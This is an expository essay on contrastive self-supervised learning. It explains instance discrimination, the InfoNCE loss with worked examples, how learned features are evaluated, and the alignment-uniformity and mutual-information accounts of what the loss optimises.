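# Instance discrimination as a proxy for transferable features, and what contrastive learning optimises

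## Instance discrimination and how learned features are tested

Contrastive self-supervised learning is a family of methods for training neural networks on unlabelled data. In computer vision, it usually takes the form of a matching task. The network receives two altered copies of one photograph along with copies of many others, and training adjusts it until it can pick out the two that belong together. This task is called instance discrimination because it treats each image, or instance, as its own class. Researchers call it a "pretext" task because they solve it only to obtain a good representation of the data, as He, Fan and colleagues (2019) explain in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*. The representation is a list of numbers for each image, from which a simple classifier or a larger system should be able to identify what the image shows.

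The matching task is therefore a proxy, and how good a proxy it is depends partly on what we mean by "good".

### One photograph, two views

An augmentation is a random change to an image. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) uses a typical recipe, which cuts out a random part of the image, enlarges it to full size, distorts the colours and then blurs the result. Running the recipe twice on a photograph of a brown dog on a beach might give one view of the dog's head in washed-out grey and another of its hind legs and some orange sand. These two views form a positive pair, and views of any other photograph are negatives.

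The encoder is the network being trained, and the vector it outputs for a view is called the embedding, or the features. In much of the work from around 2020, the encoder is a ResNet-50, a convolutional network with about 24 million weights that outputs an embedding of 2,048 numbers. During training, a small extra network called the projection head turns the embedding into a shorter vector, often of 128 numbers, and the loss applies to that vector. Researchers usually discard the head after training and keep the encoder, because the embedding works better on later tasks than the head's output does.

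Training uses no labels, so if another photograph in the same batch also shows a dog, its views still count as negatives.

### The InfoNCE loss

The standard loss for this task is InfoNCE. The name comes from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, who trained networks to recognise which of several candidates really was the next stretch of a signal, such as a speech recording. For images, the loss starts from the cosine similarity between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Write $s_+$ for the similarity between the two views of the dog, $s_1, \dots, s_K$ for the similarities between the first view and $K$ negatives, and $\tau$ for a positive number, the temperature. Then

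$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp(s_+/\tau)}{\exp(s_+/\tau) + \sum_{i=1}^{K} \exp(s_i/\tau)}.$$

The fraction is the probability that a classifier with $K+1$ options gives to the correct one. The loss is that classifier's cross-entropy, the standard penalty for putting too little probability on the right answer. A lower temperature gives more weight to the most similar negatives.

Suppose the two views of the dog have similarity 0.9 and the temperature is 0.5. The three negatives are a different dog on grass with similarity 0.5, a sailing boat with 0.1 and a teapot with −0.2. Dividing the similarities by the temperature gives 1.8, 1.0, 0.2 and −0.4, and the exponentials of these are 6.05, 2.72, 1.22 and 0.67, which sum to 10.66. The positive gets probability 6.05/10.66, or 0.57. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, also 0.57. Assigning equal probability to all four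 images would give a loss of 1.39. Most of the remaining probability, 0.26, goes to the other dog.

The loss depends on the temperature and the number of negatives as well as the embeddings. With the same four similarities, lowering the temperature from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the positive's probability to 0.98 and reduces the loss to 0.02. Keeping the temperature at 0.5 and adding three negatives with the same similarities as the first three raises the loss to 0.93. Neither change moves any of the original embeddings, so a loss value means little without the temperature and number of negatives used to compute it.

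The formula has changed very little since. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) proposes a correction to it but starts from the same definition, with cosine similarity, a temperature and $K$ negatives.

### From exemplar networks to SimCLR

Instance discrimination is older than the contrastive loss. *Unsupervised feature learning by augmenting single images* (2013) describes training a network on "surrogate classes", each made from one random image patch and its altered copies. Dosovitskiy, Fischer and colleagues developed this into the exemplar network in *Discriminative Unsupervised Feature Learning with Exemplar Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014). They cut patches of 32 by 32 pixels out of unlabelled images, made 100 or 150 versions of each by shifting, scaling, rotating and recolouring it, and trained an ordinary classifier with one output per patch. They also showed that the classifier's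 loss is the sum of two terms. The first is the loss for classifying each patch by its average features, and the second is never negative and reaches zero when the features do not change under the alterations. Even this early form of the task therefore trained the network to keep its features stable under the alterations as well as to tell patches apart.

With a small exemplar network, accuracy on object recognition rose with the number of surrogate classes up to about 8,000, then stalled or fell. Dosovitskiy and colleagues attributed this to collisions, where two patches are nearly identical but the network still has to separate them. Collisions become more common as more patches are drawn. When they first clustered similar images and treated each cluster as a class, accuracy rose by as much as 2.4 percentage points on one dataset.

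Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Feature Learning via Non-Parametric Instance Discrimination*, gave the task its present name and the clearest early argument for it. When a classifier trained on labels is shown a leopard, it also gives "jaguar" a high score and "bookcase" a low one. No label records that leopards look like jaguars, so the resemblance comes from the images. They reasoned that if training to separate classes brings out resemblance between classes, training to separate single images might bring out resemblance between images. This was a hunch about what networks tend to do, and the loss doesn't guarantee it.

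A classifier with one output per image needs a weight vector for every image, and these vectors are useless for new images. Wu and colleagues dropped the weights and compared embeddings directly, as InfoNCE does, keeping the embeddings of all training images in a store they called a memory bank. On CIFAR-10, a small dataset with ten classes, this raised the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour test from 63.0% to 80.8%.

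Two later systems made the method competitive with training on labels. Kaiming He and colleagues pointed out that the entries in a memory bank become outdated because the encoder changes after computing them. Their system, MoCo, draws its negatives from a queue of up to 65,536 recent embeddings, computed by a second encoder whose weights slowly follow those of the first. SimCLR, by Chen and colleagues, stores no embeddings between batches. It uses the other views in the batch as negatives, so a batch of 8,192 photographs supplies 16,382 negatives for each positive pair. It also uses stronger colour distortion and a nonlinear projection head. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a linear classifier reached 60.6% accuracy on MoCo's features and 69.3% on SimCLR's, both with a ResNet-50. With an encoder four times as wide, SimCLR reached 76.5%, level with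 a ResNet-50 trained on the labels.

### How researchers test the features

Those percentages come from the most common test, the linear probe. The researcher freezes the encoder, computes the embedding $h$ of every labelled training image, and fits one weight vector $w_c$ and one offset $b_c$ for each class $c$. The prediction for a new image is the class with the largest $w_c \cdot h + b_c$. For the photograph on the beach, the test is whether a linear rule can separate dogs from the other classes. A good score is mostly due to the encoder. In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, linear classifiers on a network with random weights got no more than about 17% on ImageNet.

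A linear probe can miss information that the features contain but do not encode linearly. Van den Oord and colleagues tested speech features on 41 classes of speech sound. A linear probe scored 64.6%, while a classifier with a single hidden layer scored 72.5% on the same features. A network of the same design trained on labels from start to finish scored 74.6%, so most of the 10-point gap between it and the linear probe came from the probe's limits rather than from information missing in the features.

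A linear probe can also miss useful information that the network has learned. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and computes a vector for each, but a standard linear probe uses one summary vector for the whole image. This suits contrastive training, which works on summary vectors, much better than masked image modelling, in which the network reconstructs hidden parts of an image and the useful information stays spread over the patches. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) makes this case and recommends attentive probing, in which a small trainable module weights the patches before the linear classifier. Rankings based only on linear probes are therefore likely to overrate contrastive methods. Recent papers often report several probes. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026),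 for instance, uses two linear and two attentive ones.

The nearest-neighbour test needs no training. Wu and colleagues find the 200 training images whose embeddings are most similar to that of the new image. Each votes for its own class, with more similar images given more weight, and the class with the highest total is the prediction. This test is stricter than a linear probe, which can learn to ignore features that vary a lot but are irrelevant to the task. Those features still affect the distances between embeddings, which the nearest-neighbour test uses directly. Features from the split-brain autoencoder, an earlier method that predicts some channels of an image from others, gave 35.4% accuracy on ImageNet with a linear classifier but only 11.8% with nearest neighbours. For the ResNet-50 of Wu and colleagues, the figures were 54.0% and 46.5%.

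Few-shot classification measures how well a model classifies images when it has only a few labels to learn from. One form keeps the encoder frozen and uses a nearest-centroid classifier, which averages the embeddings of the few labelled images in each class and assigns a new image to the class with the closest average. This works badly when a class forms separate clusters. If dogs outdoors and dogs on sofas have quite different embeddings, their average lies between the two groups, perhaps close to another class. Another form trains the whole network further on a small share of the labels. With 1% of ImageNet's labels, about 13 images per class, Chen and colleagues' pretrained network had the correct class among its five best guesses 75.5% of the time, against 48.4% for a network trained on those labels alone. With so few examples, the score also depends on which images are labelled, and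 fine distinctions that the features contain may not show up.

Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and trains the whole network, including the encoder, on the new task. It is often closest to how engineers use such networks, and it usually gives the highest scores. It is also the least direct test of the features, because they change during the test. Given enough labels, the further training can make up for poor starting weights. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on 12 datasets and also trained the same network from random weights. On Food-101, a set of photographs of dishes, the pretrained network scored 89.4% and the one trained from random weights scored 88.3%. On Caltech-101, which has far fewer images, the scores were 94.1% and 72.5%. A fine-tuning score can therefore be very weak evidence about pretraining without the random-weights score for comparison, which is why *Physics-Aware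 Self-Supervised Pretraining on Multi-Domain Raman Spectra* (2026) lists training from scratch as a separate evaluation protocol. The length of fine-tuning also affects the comparison. He and colleagues used fixed, fairly short schedules because detectors trained for long enough from random weights can catch up with pretrained ones.

In *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification*, Marks, Knott and colleagues (2024) measured how much these differences matter in practice. They ranked 26 pretrained models by each test on ImageNet and compared the rankings with those on eleven other datasets. Once they had normalised the features, linear probes and nearest neighbours ranked the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.99, where 1 would mean the same order. The linear probe on ImageNet was also the best overall predictor of results on the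 other datasets, with an average correlation of 0.85. However, fine-tuning on 10% of ImageNet's labels better predicted which model would do best after fine-tuning on a new dataset.

All of these comparisons concern classification, and their agreement does not extend to every use of the features, so a claim that some features are "better" needs to name the test. In *What Makes Instance Discrimination Good for Transfer Learning?*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2020) report that a contrastive encoder scored ten points below a label-trained one on ImageNet's classes but performed better after fine-tuning for object detection on the PASCAL VOC dataset.

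### Three readings of "poor proxy"

The claim that instance discrimination is a poor proxy can mean any of three things, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

The complaint may be that a lower loss need not mean better features. In *Contrastive Representation Learning*, a review of the field, Le-Khac, Healy and Smeaton (2020) describe success at separating similar from dissimilar samples as an approximate gauge of a representation's quality. Wu and colleagues had some support for this, since nearest-neighbour accuracy kept rising as the loss fell during their training run. But Chen and colleagues compared encoders trained at several temperatures, with and without normalising the vectors to unit length, and recorded how often each picked the right partner out of 4,096 examples. The encoder with the best linear-probe accuracy, 64.4%, picked correctly 87.8% of the time, while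 the one that picked correctly most often, 92.1% of the time, had the worst probe accuracy of the six, 57.0%. The loss therefore seems usable for following a single run but unreliable for choosing between training settings. Even within a run, it is an uncertain guide to when to stop, and Ericsson, Gouk and colleagues (2021) note in *Self-Supervised Representation Learning* that pretraining has no simple validation signal for that decision.

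The complaint may instead be that the task is a poor target, so that even a perfect solution could have poor features. Some near-perfect solutions do. When Chen and colleagues used only one kind of augmentation, the network could match views almost without error, but its features were still weak. They suspected that with cropping alone it was matching colours, since different crops of one photograph tend to share a palette, so orange sand is enough to pair up the views of the beach. Kaiming He and colleagues found a different shortcut. Batch normalisation, a standard layer that rescales activations using statistics of the whole batch, appeared to leak information about which views belonged together, and the network reached a low loss without learning good features. Optimising harder would not have solved either problem. The first group changed the task by distorting colours, and the second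 changed the training set-up by shuffling the batch.

The intended solution also has a drawback. Dosovitskiy and colleagues warned that a network trained to disregard colour cannot be expected to tell black panthers from pumas. But many encoders can reach the same low loss, and the architecture and training procedure favour some of them over others, a tendency known as inductive bias. Training may therefore avoid the bad solutions even though they exist. To reject instance discrimination outright as a training objective, one would have to show that all encoders with low loss have poor features, or at least that training tends to find those that do.

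The last reading concerns the method, and compares the encoder that instance discrimination produces in practice with one trained on labels, one trained by reconstructing hidden patches, or one with random weights. In early tests by Chen and colleagues, SimCLR's features, once fine-tuned, did as well as or better than label-trained ones on 10 of 12 datasets. A method can succeed in this sense even if its loss is a poor measure and its target admits bad solutions, as long as training usually finds good ones. The result depends on a fair comparison, however. Marks and colleagues found that most of the performance differences between discriminative methods, including contrastive ones, and generative methods came from the network architecture, which researchers had often changed at the same time as the training task.

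## Alignment and uniformity

Many encoders can reach the same low loss, and the best-known account of what they have in common comes from *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* (Wang and Isola, 2020). Wang and Isola proved that InfoNCE optimises two geometric properties in the limit of many negatives. Alignment means that views of the same image have nearly the same embedding. Uniformity means that the embeddings of all images are spread evenly over the hypersphere. They also argued from experiments that both properties make features more useful. The proof has held up, and several papers refined it in 2026. The argument about usefulness is weaker, because an encoder can have both properties and still mix up cats and dogs.

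### Measuring the two properties

Both definitions assume that embeddings have length 1, so each embedding is a point on a sphere. This sphere is a circle when embeddings have two dimensions, and the analogous surface in 128-dimensional space when they have 128. The function $f$ maps a view $x$ to its point $f(x)$ on the sphere, and includes the projection head if the network has one.

The alignment metric is the average distance between the two members of a positive pair, raised to a power $\alpha$ that is usually 2:

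$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_{\text{pos}}}\,\|f(x)-f(y)\|^{\alpha}.$$

Here $p_{\text{pos}}$ is the distribution of positive pairs. Lower values mean better alignment, and zero is perfect alignment. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, so the two views of the dog on the beach, with similarity 0.9, contribute 0.2.

The uniformity metric compares two views $x$ and $y$ drawn independently from the data:

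$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}} = \log\, \mathbb{E}_{x,y\sim p_{\text{data}}}\; e^{-t\|f(x)-f(y)\|^{2}}.$$

The constant $t$ is positive and usually 2. The exponential is 1 when two points coincide and falls quickly as they move apart, so the average depends mostly on close neighbours, much like the energy of charges that repel each other. Lower values mean a more even spread. The metric reaches its maximum, 0, only when every input has the same embedding. Its minimum, which requires a perfectly even spread, approaches $-2t$ (−4 for the usual $t$) as the number of dimensions grows.

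The average squared distance between embeddings is a simpler measure, but it cannot measure uniformity because any distribution centred on the origin maximises it. An encoder that put half of all images at the north pole and half at the south pole would score as well as one that spread them evenly. The uniformity metric gives this encoder −0.69, which is far from the optimum in high dimensions.

### How InfoNCE splits in two

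Take a view $x$, its positive $y$ and $K$ negatives $x_1,\dots,x_K$. Since the logarithm of a fraction is a difference, the loss for this view is

$$-\frac{f(x)\cdot f(y)}{\tau} + \log\Big(e^{f(x)\cdot f(y)/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f(x)\cdot f(x_i)/\tau}\Big).$$

For the dog on the beach with three negatives, this is −1.8 + 2.37, which gives the loss of 0.57 from the earlier example.

The sum grows with every added negative, so the loss rises roughly as $\log K$. Subtracting $\log K$ is the same as dividing everything inside the logarithm by $K$. The positive's share then shrinks to nothing as $K$ grows, because its exponential can never exceed $e^{1/\tau}$. What remains inside the logarithm is an average over random negatives, and by the law of large numbers it approaches its expected value. All these quantities are bounded, so we can take the limit first and average over positive pairs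 afterwards. The result is

$$\lim_{K\to\infty}\big(\mathcal{L}-\log K\big) = -\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[f(x)\cdot f(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{x'}\, e^{f(x)\cdot f(x')/\tau}\Big].$$

When $\alpha$ is 2, the alignment term on the left equals $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}/(2\tau)$ minus a constant. It is lowest exactly when the two embeddings in every positive pair are identical. The spreading term on the right depends only on the overall distribution of embeddings and measures how crowded the region around a typical embedding is.

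It takes more work to show that an even spread minimises the spreading term. Wang and Isola first prove that some distribution on the sphere attains the minimum. They then show that in any such distribution all occupied points are equally crowded, meaning the inner average is the same at each of them, so moving the logarithm outside both averages doesn't change the value. The spreading term then equals the uniformity metric with $t = 1/(2\tau)$, plus a constant, and only the even spread minimises that metric.

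The last step also shows that the temperature sets the scale at which the loss measures crowding. A temperature of 0.25 corresponds to $t=2$, and 0.07 to a $t$ of about 7, where only very close neighbours count. The position of the logarithm is also important, because if it were inside both averages, only the centre of the distribution would matter and the two-pole encoder would be optimal.

In *Shared Gaussianization*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the limit to derive an exact formula for how far an encoder's loss is above the best possible loss. The excess is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}/(2\tau)$ plus a penalty for uneven spread, which is never negative and is zero only for the uniform distribution. An average squared distance of 0.2 between positives therefore adds 0.2 to the loss at a temperature of 0.5 and 1.0 at a temperature of 0.1.

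### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes a fixed temperature and negatives drawn independently from the data. It also assumes that the two members of a positive pair are interchangeable and that each, taken alone, follows the same distribution as the data. Whiteley (2026), in *Similarity search generalisation in contrastive learning with InfoNCE loss*, calls this last condition unrealistic because a transformed image need not follow the distribution of the originals. The objection applies when one member of the pair is an untouched photograph. In SimCLR, both members and all the negatives are views produced by the same random transformation procedure, so the condition holds if "the data" means the views.

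A more consequential assumption is that the minimum is taken over all mathematically well-behaved functions from images to the sphere, so the theorem doesn't account for the architecture or the training procedure. The theorem also requires that a perfectly uniform encoder exist. Wang and Isola show that one does when the inputs have at least as many dimensions as the surface of the sphere and their density is bounded. One may not exist when the data lie on a lower-dimensional surface.

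Training uses a finite number of negatives, $K$. Wang and Isola bounded the difference between the loss and its limit as $K$ grows by a quantity that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{K}$, and Whiteley improved the rate to $1/K$. At the improved rate, going from 256 negatives to 65,536 shrinks the error by a factor of about 256 rather than 16. At low temperatures, the constants matter more than the rate. One term in Wang and Isola's bound is $e^{2/\tau}/K$. With 65,536 negatives, it is below 0.001 at a temperature of 0.5, but about 39 million at 0.07, the temperature of their best purely contrastive encoder on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The true error may be far smaller, but the bound does not show that training at such a temperature is close to the limit. Wang and Isola also proved that, with a single negative, the encoders that minimise the loss are exactly those that are both perfectly aligned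 and perfectly uniform, provided such encoders exist.

*When Softmax Fails at the Top* examines the most similar negatives, which matter a great deal when $K$ is finite. InfoNCE's probabilities are exactly right if the winning candidate is the one with the highest similarity after adding random Gumbel noise. This noise has no upper limit, but cosine similarities cannot exceed 1. In one trained encoder, the distribution of the highest negative similarities had an upper limit, and the Gumbel model fitted it poorly. Correcting the loss for such cases improved frozen features on five image benchmarks.

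### Why a finite dataset cannot satisfy both

A perfectly aligned encoder maps all views of a photograph to a single point. A dataset of $N$ photographs then occupies at most $N$ points, however many views the augmentations produce. A uniform distribution assigns zero probability to any finite set of points, so an encoder trained on a finite dataset cannot be both perfectly aligned and perfectly uniform.

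An encoder that maps all views of a photograph to one point can come close to a uniform distribution on the sphere. Wang and Isola prove that the most evenly spread arrangements of $N$ points approach the uniform distribution as $N$ grows, so ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs can cover a low-dimensional sphere quite densely. The encoder can also fill the gaps by spreading the views of each photograph over a small patch, but this reduces alignment somewhat.

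Augmentations can also limit alignment. *InfoNCE Induces Gaussian Distribution* (Betser, Gofer et al., 2026) defines a number $\eta^2$ between 0 and 1 that measures how well the most predictable property of a view can be predicted from the original image. If the embeddings average to zero, as they do in a uniform distribution, the average similarity of positive pairs cannot exceed $\eta^2$. For example, if an image is a single normally distributed number and a view is a noisy copy that has a correlation of 0.9 with it, the limit is 0.81. For real images, the bound may not restrict alignment at all. If every view reveals the class of its image, such as dog, then the class is perfectly predictable, so $\eta^2$ is 1 and the bound allows perfect alignment.

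### Approximately Gaussian embeddings

If a point is uniformly distributed on a high-dimensional sphere, any one of its coordinates, or any small set of them together, approximately follows a Gaussian distribution. Betser and colleagues used this classical result to predict the distribution of contrastive embeddings. They derived the uniform distribution in two ways. The first assumes that alignment plateaus during training, leaving only the spreading term to optimise. The second adds a small term to the loss that favours short, widely dispersed embeddings and vanishes as the dimension grows. *Inference via Interpolation* (2024) had made a related argument earlier. It treats the spreading term as an estimate of entropy, a measure of dispersion, and a Gaussian has the most entropy of any distribution with a given average squared length.

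To test the prediction, Betser and colleagues trained the same ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 twice from identical starting weights, once with InfoNCE and once with labels. They applied a standard test of normality to each coordinate of the embeddings. With InfoNCE, 96.1% of coordinates were consistent with a normal distribution, against 6.2% with labels. The lengths of the embeddings before normalisation varied by 9% of their mean with InfoNCE and by 50% with labels. Since only the training objective differed, this is good evidence that the contrastive loss produces the Gaussian shape.

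Other losses produce it too. In DINO, a self-supervised model trained without negatives, 97.0% of coordinates passed the same test, as did 96.8% in the image encoder of CLIP, which learns by matching photographs to captions. Two networks trained on ImageNet labels scored 0% and 42.2%, but they also differ from DINO and CLIP in architecture, so training may not explain the whole gap.

The theory concerns ideal solutions in very high dimensions, and Betser and colleagues do not prove that training reaches them. They also note that classes may stay well separated even when the embeddings as a whole look Gaussian. The classes could equally be poorly separated, because the overall distribution does not determine which image has which embedding.

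### The loss as energy and as search

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Mechanics of Contrastive Representation Learning*, showed that as the number of negatives grows, the loss and its gradient both converge. Convergence of the gradient matters because training follows it. They then studied a simplified problem in which each point $z$ on the sphere has a fixed value $U(z)$, the negative of the average similarity between an embedding at $z$ and its positives. The goal is to keep the average of $U$ low while keeping the embeddings as dispersed as possible. Exactly one distribution does this best, and its density is proportional to $e^{-U(z)/\tau}$.

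If positives have an average similarity of 0.9 in one region and 0.5 in another, the better-aligned region is 2.2 times as dense at a temperature of 0.5 and 55 times as dense at 0.1. Cai and colleagues therefore describe uniformity as spreading within the well-aligned part of the sphere rather than as a force that opposes alignment everywhere. If alignment is equally good everywhere, the density is constant, which agrees with Wang and Isola. This is a substantial simplification, because in real training the cost function changes whenever the encoder does, and the loss as a function of the network's weights generally doesn't have a single minimum.

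Whiteley interprets the same loss as a measure of search quality. Suppose a user searches a collection of $K$ unseen images with a query image, and the system returns one at random, favouring those whose embeddings are most similar to the query's. An ideal system would weight each image by how much more likely it is to arise as a positive of the query than as a random draw from the data. InfoNCE minus $\log K$ differs from the cross-entropy between the two systems by an amount that shrinks like $1/K$. The result requires that every possible positive could also occur in the data.

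This reading is useful because it makes the target explicit. The loss trains the encoder to reproduce the notion of similarity built into the positive pairs. If the augmentations never turn one dog photograph into something that another could have produced, the ideal search has no reason to return the second dog for the first. (An older reading, in terms of mutual information, has problems of its own.)

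### The experiments of 2020

Wang and Isola first visualised the embeddings of small networks on CIFAR-10, giving each network two outputs so that the embeddings lay on a circle. The contrastive network spread the images around the circle more evenly than a network trained with labels or an untrained one, and it kept positive pairs close together.

For the main test, they trained 306 encoders on STL-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They varied the loss, temperature, batch size, embedding dimension and training length, and measured alignment, uniformity and accuracy on held-out images. The most accurate encoders scored well on both alignment and uniformity. The same pattern appeared among 64 encoders tested on estimating depth in indoor scenes, 45 trained on the ImageNet subset and 108 trained on sentences from books.

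They also trained encoders directly on a weighted sum of the two metrics, without InfoNCE. The table compares the results.

| Test | InfoNCE | Alignment and uniformity only |
|---|---|---|
| STL-10, linear probe | 80.46% | 81.15% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes, linear probe | 72.80% | 74.60% |
| ImageNet, all classes, linear probe | 67.5% | 67.69% |
| Depth error, later layer (lower is better) | 0.7024 | 0.7014 |
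| Depth error, earlier layer (lower is better) | 0.7575 | 0.7592 |
| Movie-review sentiment | 77.51% | 73.76% |
| Product-review sentiment | 83.86% | 80.95% |

On images, training with the two metrics alone worked about as well as training with InfoNCE. Wang and Isola say it worked consistently better on STL-10 and depth prediction, but InfoNCE did better in one of the two depth results, and most of the differences are small. They report random variation only for InfoNCE on full ImageNet, where it was 0.1 points over five runs.

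The metrics did clearly worse on text. The encoders learned from BookCorpus, a collection of books, with neighbouring sentences as positive pairs. The method, Quick-Thought Vectors, departs from the conditions of the theorem because it uses separate encoders for the two sentences and does not normalise the embeddings during training. That may explain the gap, but the experiment does not test it.

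To test whether alignment and uniformity cause good performance, Wang and Isola took an STL-10 encoder trained at a poor temperature, 2.5, and continued training it on the two metrics. When they optimised only one metric, it improved, but the other metric and the accuracy got worse. When they optimised both, accuracy rose steadily. In separate runs, accuracy stayed fairly good as long as the weights on the two metrics differed by less than a factor of about four. With far too much weight on alignment, the encoder mapped all images to one point.

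The researchers changed the loss and saw the accuracy change, which is better evidence than a correlation. But further training changes the whole encoder, including which images it places close together. The test shows that improving both metrics by training this network on these augmented images improves its features, but it doesn't show whether any encoder with the same two scores would be equally good.

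### A test on particle collisions

In a recent particle physics experiment, InfoNCE outperformed every combination of alignment and uniformity the researchers tried. In *CLEAR*, Chen, Shang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on simulated collisions for the BESIII detector in Beijing and tested whether it could recognise 100 ways a particle called the J/ψ decays. They replaced InfoNCE with alignment plus $\lambda$ times uniformity, rescaled so that the weights summed to one, and tried six values of $\lambda$. The embeddings collapsed with alignment alone. Equal weights worked best, but InfoNCE beat them by 1.21 percentage points with nearest neighbours, 1.59 with a linear probe, 1.50 with a small nonlinear classifier and 1.67 after fine-tuning.

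The comparison warrants caution because its positive pairs were different collisions with the same decay label. The task was therefore not instance discrimination, and alignment itself pulled each class together. The two losses also measured crowding at different scales. InfoNCE used a temperature of 0.1, which corresponds to $t=5$, while the uniformity metric used $t=2$ throughout. Wang and Isola had tried values of $t$ from 1 to 8, and similar tuning might have closed some of the gap.

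The best balance also depended on the task. The physicists found that more weight on uniformity helped detect types of decay absent from training. On one pair of these decays, a mix with $\lambda=0.1$ scored 0.85, against 0.77 for InfoNCE, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Losses with the same ideal solution can produce different features in practice. InfoNCE takes a logarithm for each view before averaging, whereas the uniformity metric averages first, which gives the most crowded regions more influence. Ruoyu Zhao and colleagues give a clearer example. Their loss averages the embeddings of two views and tests whether these averages, after a random rescaling, are Gaussian. The average is shorter when the two embeddings differ, so a single test detects both misalignment and uneven spread. The loss has exactly the same ideal solutions as InfoNCE. In simulations, however, training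 with it preserved details specific to individual views until the researchers added a strong enough separate penalty for misalignment. Their theory predicts that InfoNCE removes such details once the embeddings are nearly uniform.

### Four images on a circle

An encoder can achieve perfect alignment and uniformity and still have poor features. For example, it could map two cat images and two dog images to four evenly spaced points on a circle, with all views of an image at the same point. The order around the circle could be cat, cat, dog, dog or cat, dog, cat, dog. Both orders are equally aligned and uniform, but a straight line can separate the cats from the dogs only in the first.

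| | Cat, cat, dog, dog | Cat, dog, cat, dog |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment metric | 0 | 0 |
| Uniformity metric, $t=2$ | −4.40 | −4.40 |
| InfoNCE, $\tau=0.5$, other three images as negatives | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Distance between class means | 1.41 | 0 |
| Best accuracy of a linear classifier | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

Of the six pairs of images used to calculate uniformity, four are neighbours, with a squared distance of 2, and two are opposite each other, with a squared distance of 4. The average of $e^{-2\cdot 2}$ over the four pairs and $e^{-2\cdot 4}$ over the two is 0.0123, and its logarithm is −4.40. A perfectly even spread over the whole circle has a uniformity of −1.57. The value here is lower only because the calculation, like Wang and Isola's code, leaves out each point's distance to itself. Including those zero distances gives −1.35.

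In the first order, a diagonal line through the centre puts both cats on one side and both dogs on the other. In the alternating order, both class means lie at the centre of the circle, so neither a line nor a nearest-centroid classifier can separate the classes. The nearest neighbours of every cat are dogs. Yet the alternating order has perfect alignment and is as uniform as any arrangement of four points on a circle can be.

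The example works because the metrics depend on where the points are, not on which image occupies each point. If two images swap places, along with all their views, alignment, uniformity and InfoNCE stay exactly the same. With four images, two thirds of the possible label assignments are linearly separable. With ten cats and ten dogs spaced evenly round the circle, only 20 of the 184,756 possible assignments are. More dimensions make it easier for a classifier to separate its training images, but that does not help with new images if cats and dogs are scattered at random.

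Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved a general version in *Chaos is a Ladder*. Suppose an encoder has perfect alignment and spreads images from $C$ classes as evenly as possible, but places them at random with respect to class. It attains the minimum InfoNCE loss, yet with enough images its classification accuracy is hardly better than chance ($1/C$), so about 10% for ten classes.

Uniformity does not require the images of a class to be scattered. If two cat images and two dog images are spaced evenly around a circle in the order cat, cat, dog, dog, each class still has its own half. Alignment and uniformity are compatible with both excellent and useless features.

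Contrastive learning needs both alignment and uniformity. An encoder that sent every image to the same point would align positive pairs perfectly, while one that only spread embeddings out could scatter the views of a single dog across the whole sphere. Together, the two properties ensure that an embedding is stable under the augmentations and still distinguishes one image from another. But they cannot explain why two different dogs should have similar embeddings. In Wang and Isola's experiments, something else must have favoured the useful arrangements among the many that scored equally well. Possible explanations are the views that different images have in common and the network's own tendency to give similar images similar embeddings.

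## Mutual information and the recovery of latent factors

Two stronger claims about InfoNCE might explain why its features are useful. The first is that minimising the loss maximises the mutual information between the two views of an image. The second is that minimising it recovers the hidden factors behind each image, such as the dog's position, its colour and the direction of the light. A theorem supports each claim, but the first explains little about the quality of features, and the second depends on premises that ordinary augmentations violate.

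### A lower bound on mutual information

Mutual information measures how much knowing one random quantity reduces our uncertainty about another. For two quantities $X$ and $Y$, it is

$$I(X;Y) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(y\mid x) - \log p(y)\big].$$

Here $p(y)$ is the probability of $y$, $p(y\mid x)$ is its probability once we know $x$, and the average is over pairs that occur together. If $X$ and $Y$ are independent, the two probabilities are equal and the mutual information is zero. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose two views can each be traced to exactly one of ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs, and have nothing in common except their source. Their mutual information is then $\log(1{,}280{,}000)$, or 14.1 nats.

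The link to InfoNCE comes from treating the loss as a guessing game. Suppose we hide the positive at a random position among $N$ candidates, where $N = K+1$, and ask a classifier to find it. At the start, the uncertainty about the position is $\log N$ nats. The candidates alone don't reduce it, because the positive on its own looks like any other draw from the data. The only clue is the relationship between the first view and its partner, which is worth at most $I(X;Y)$ nats. At least $\log N - I(X;Y)$ nats of uncertainty remain, and no classifier can have an average cross-entropy below that. Rearranging gives

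$$I(X;Y) \;\ge\; \log N - \mathcal{L}.$$

The loss for the dog on the beach with three negatives is 0.57. If this were the average loss, the two views would share at least 1.39 − 0.57 = 0.82 nats of information.

The loss is never negative, so the bound cannot exceed $\log N$, however much information the views share. This limit is 5.5 nats for 256 candidates and 11.1 nats for the 65,537 that MoCo uses. The temperature also limits the bound. Because cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, the bound cannot exceed $2/\tau$, which is 4 nats at a temperature of 0.5.

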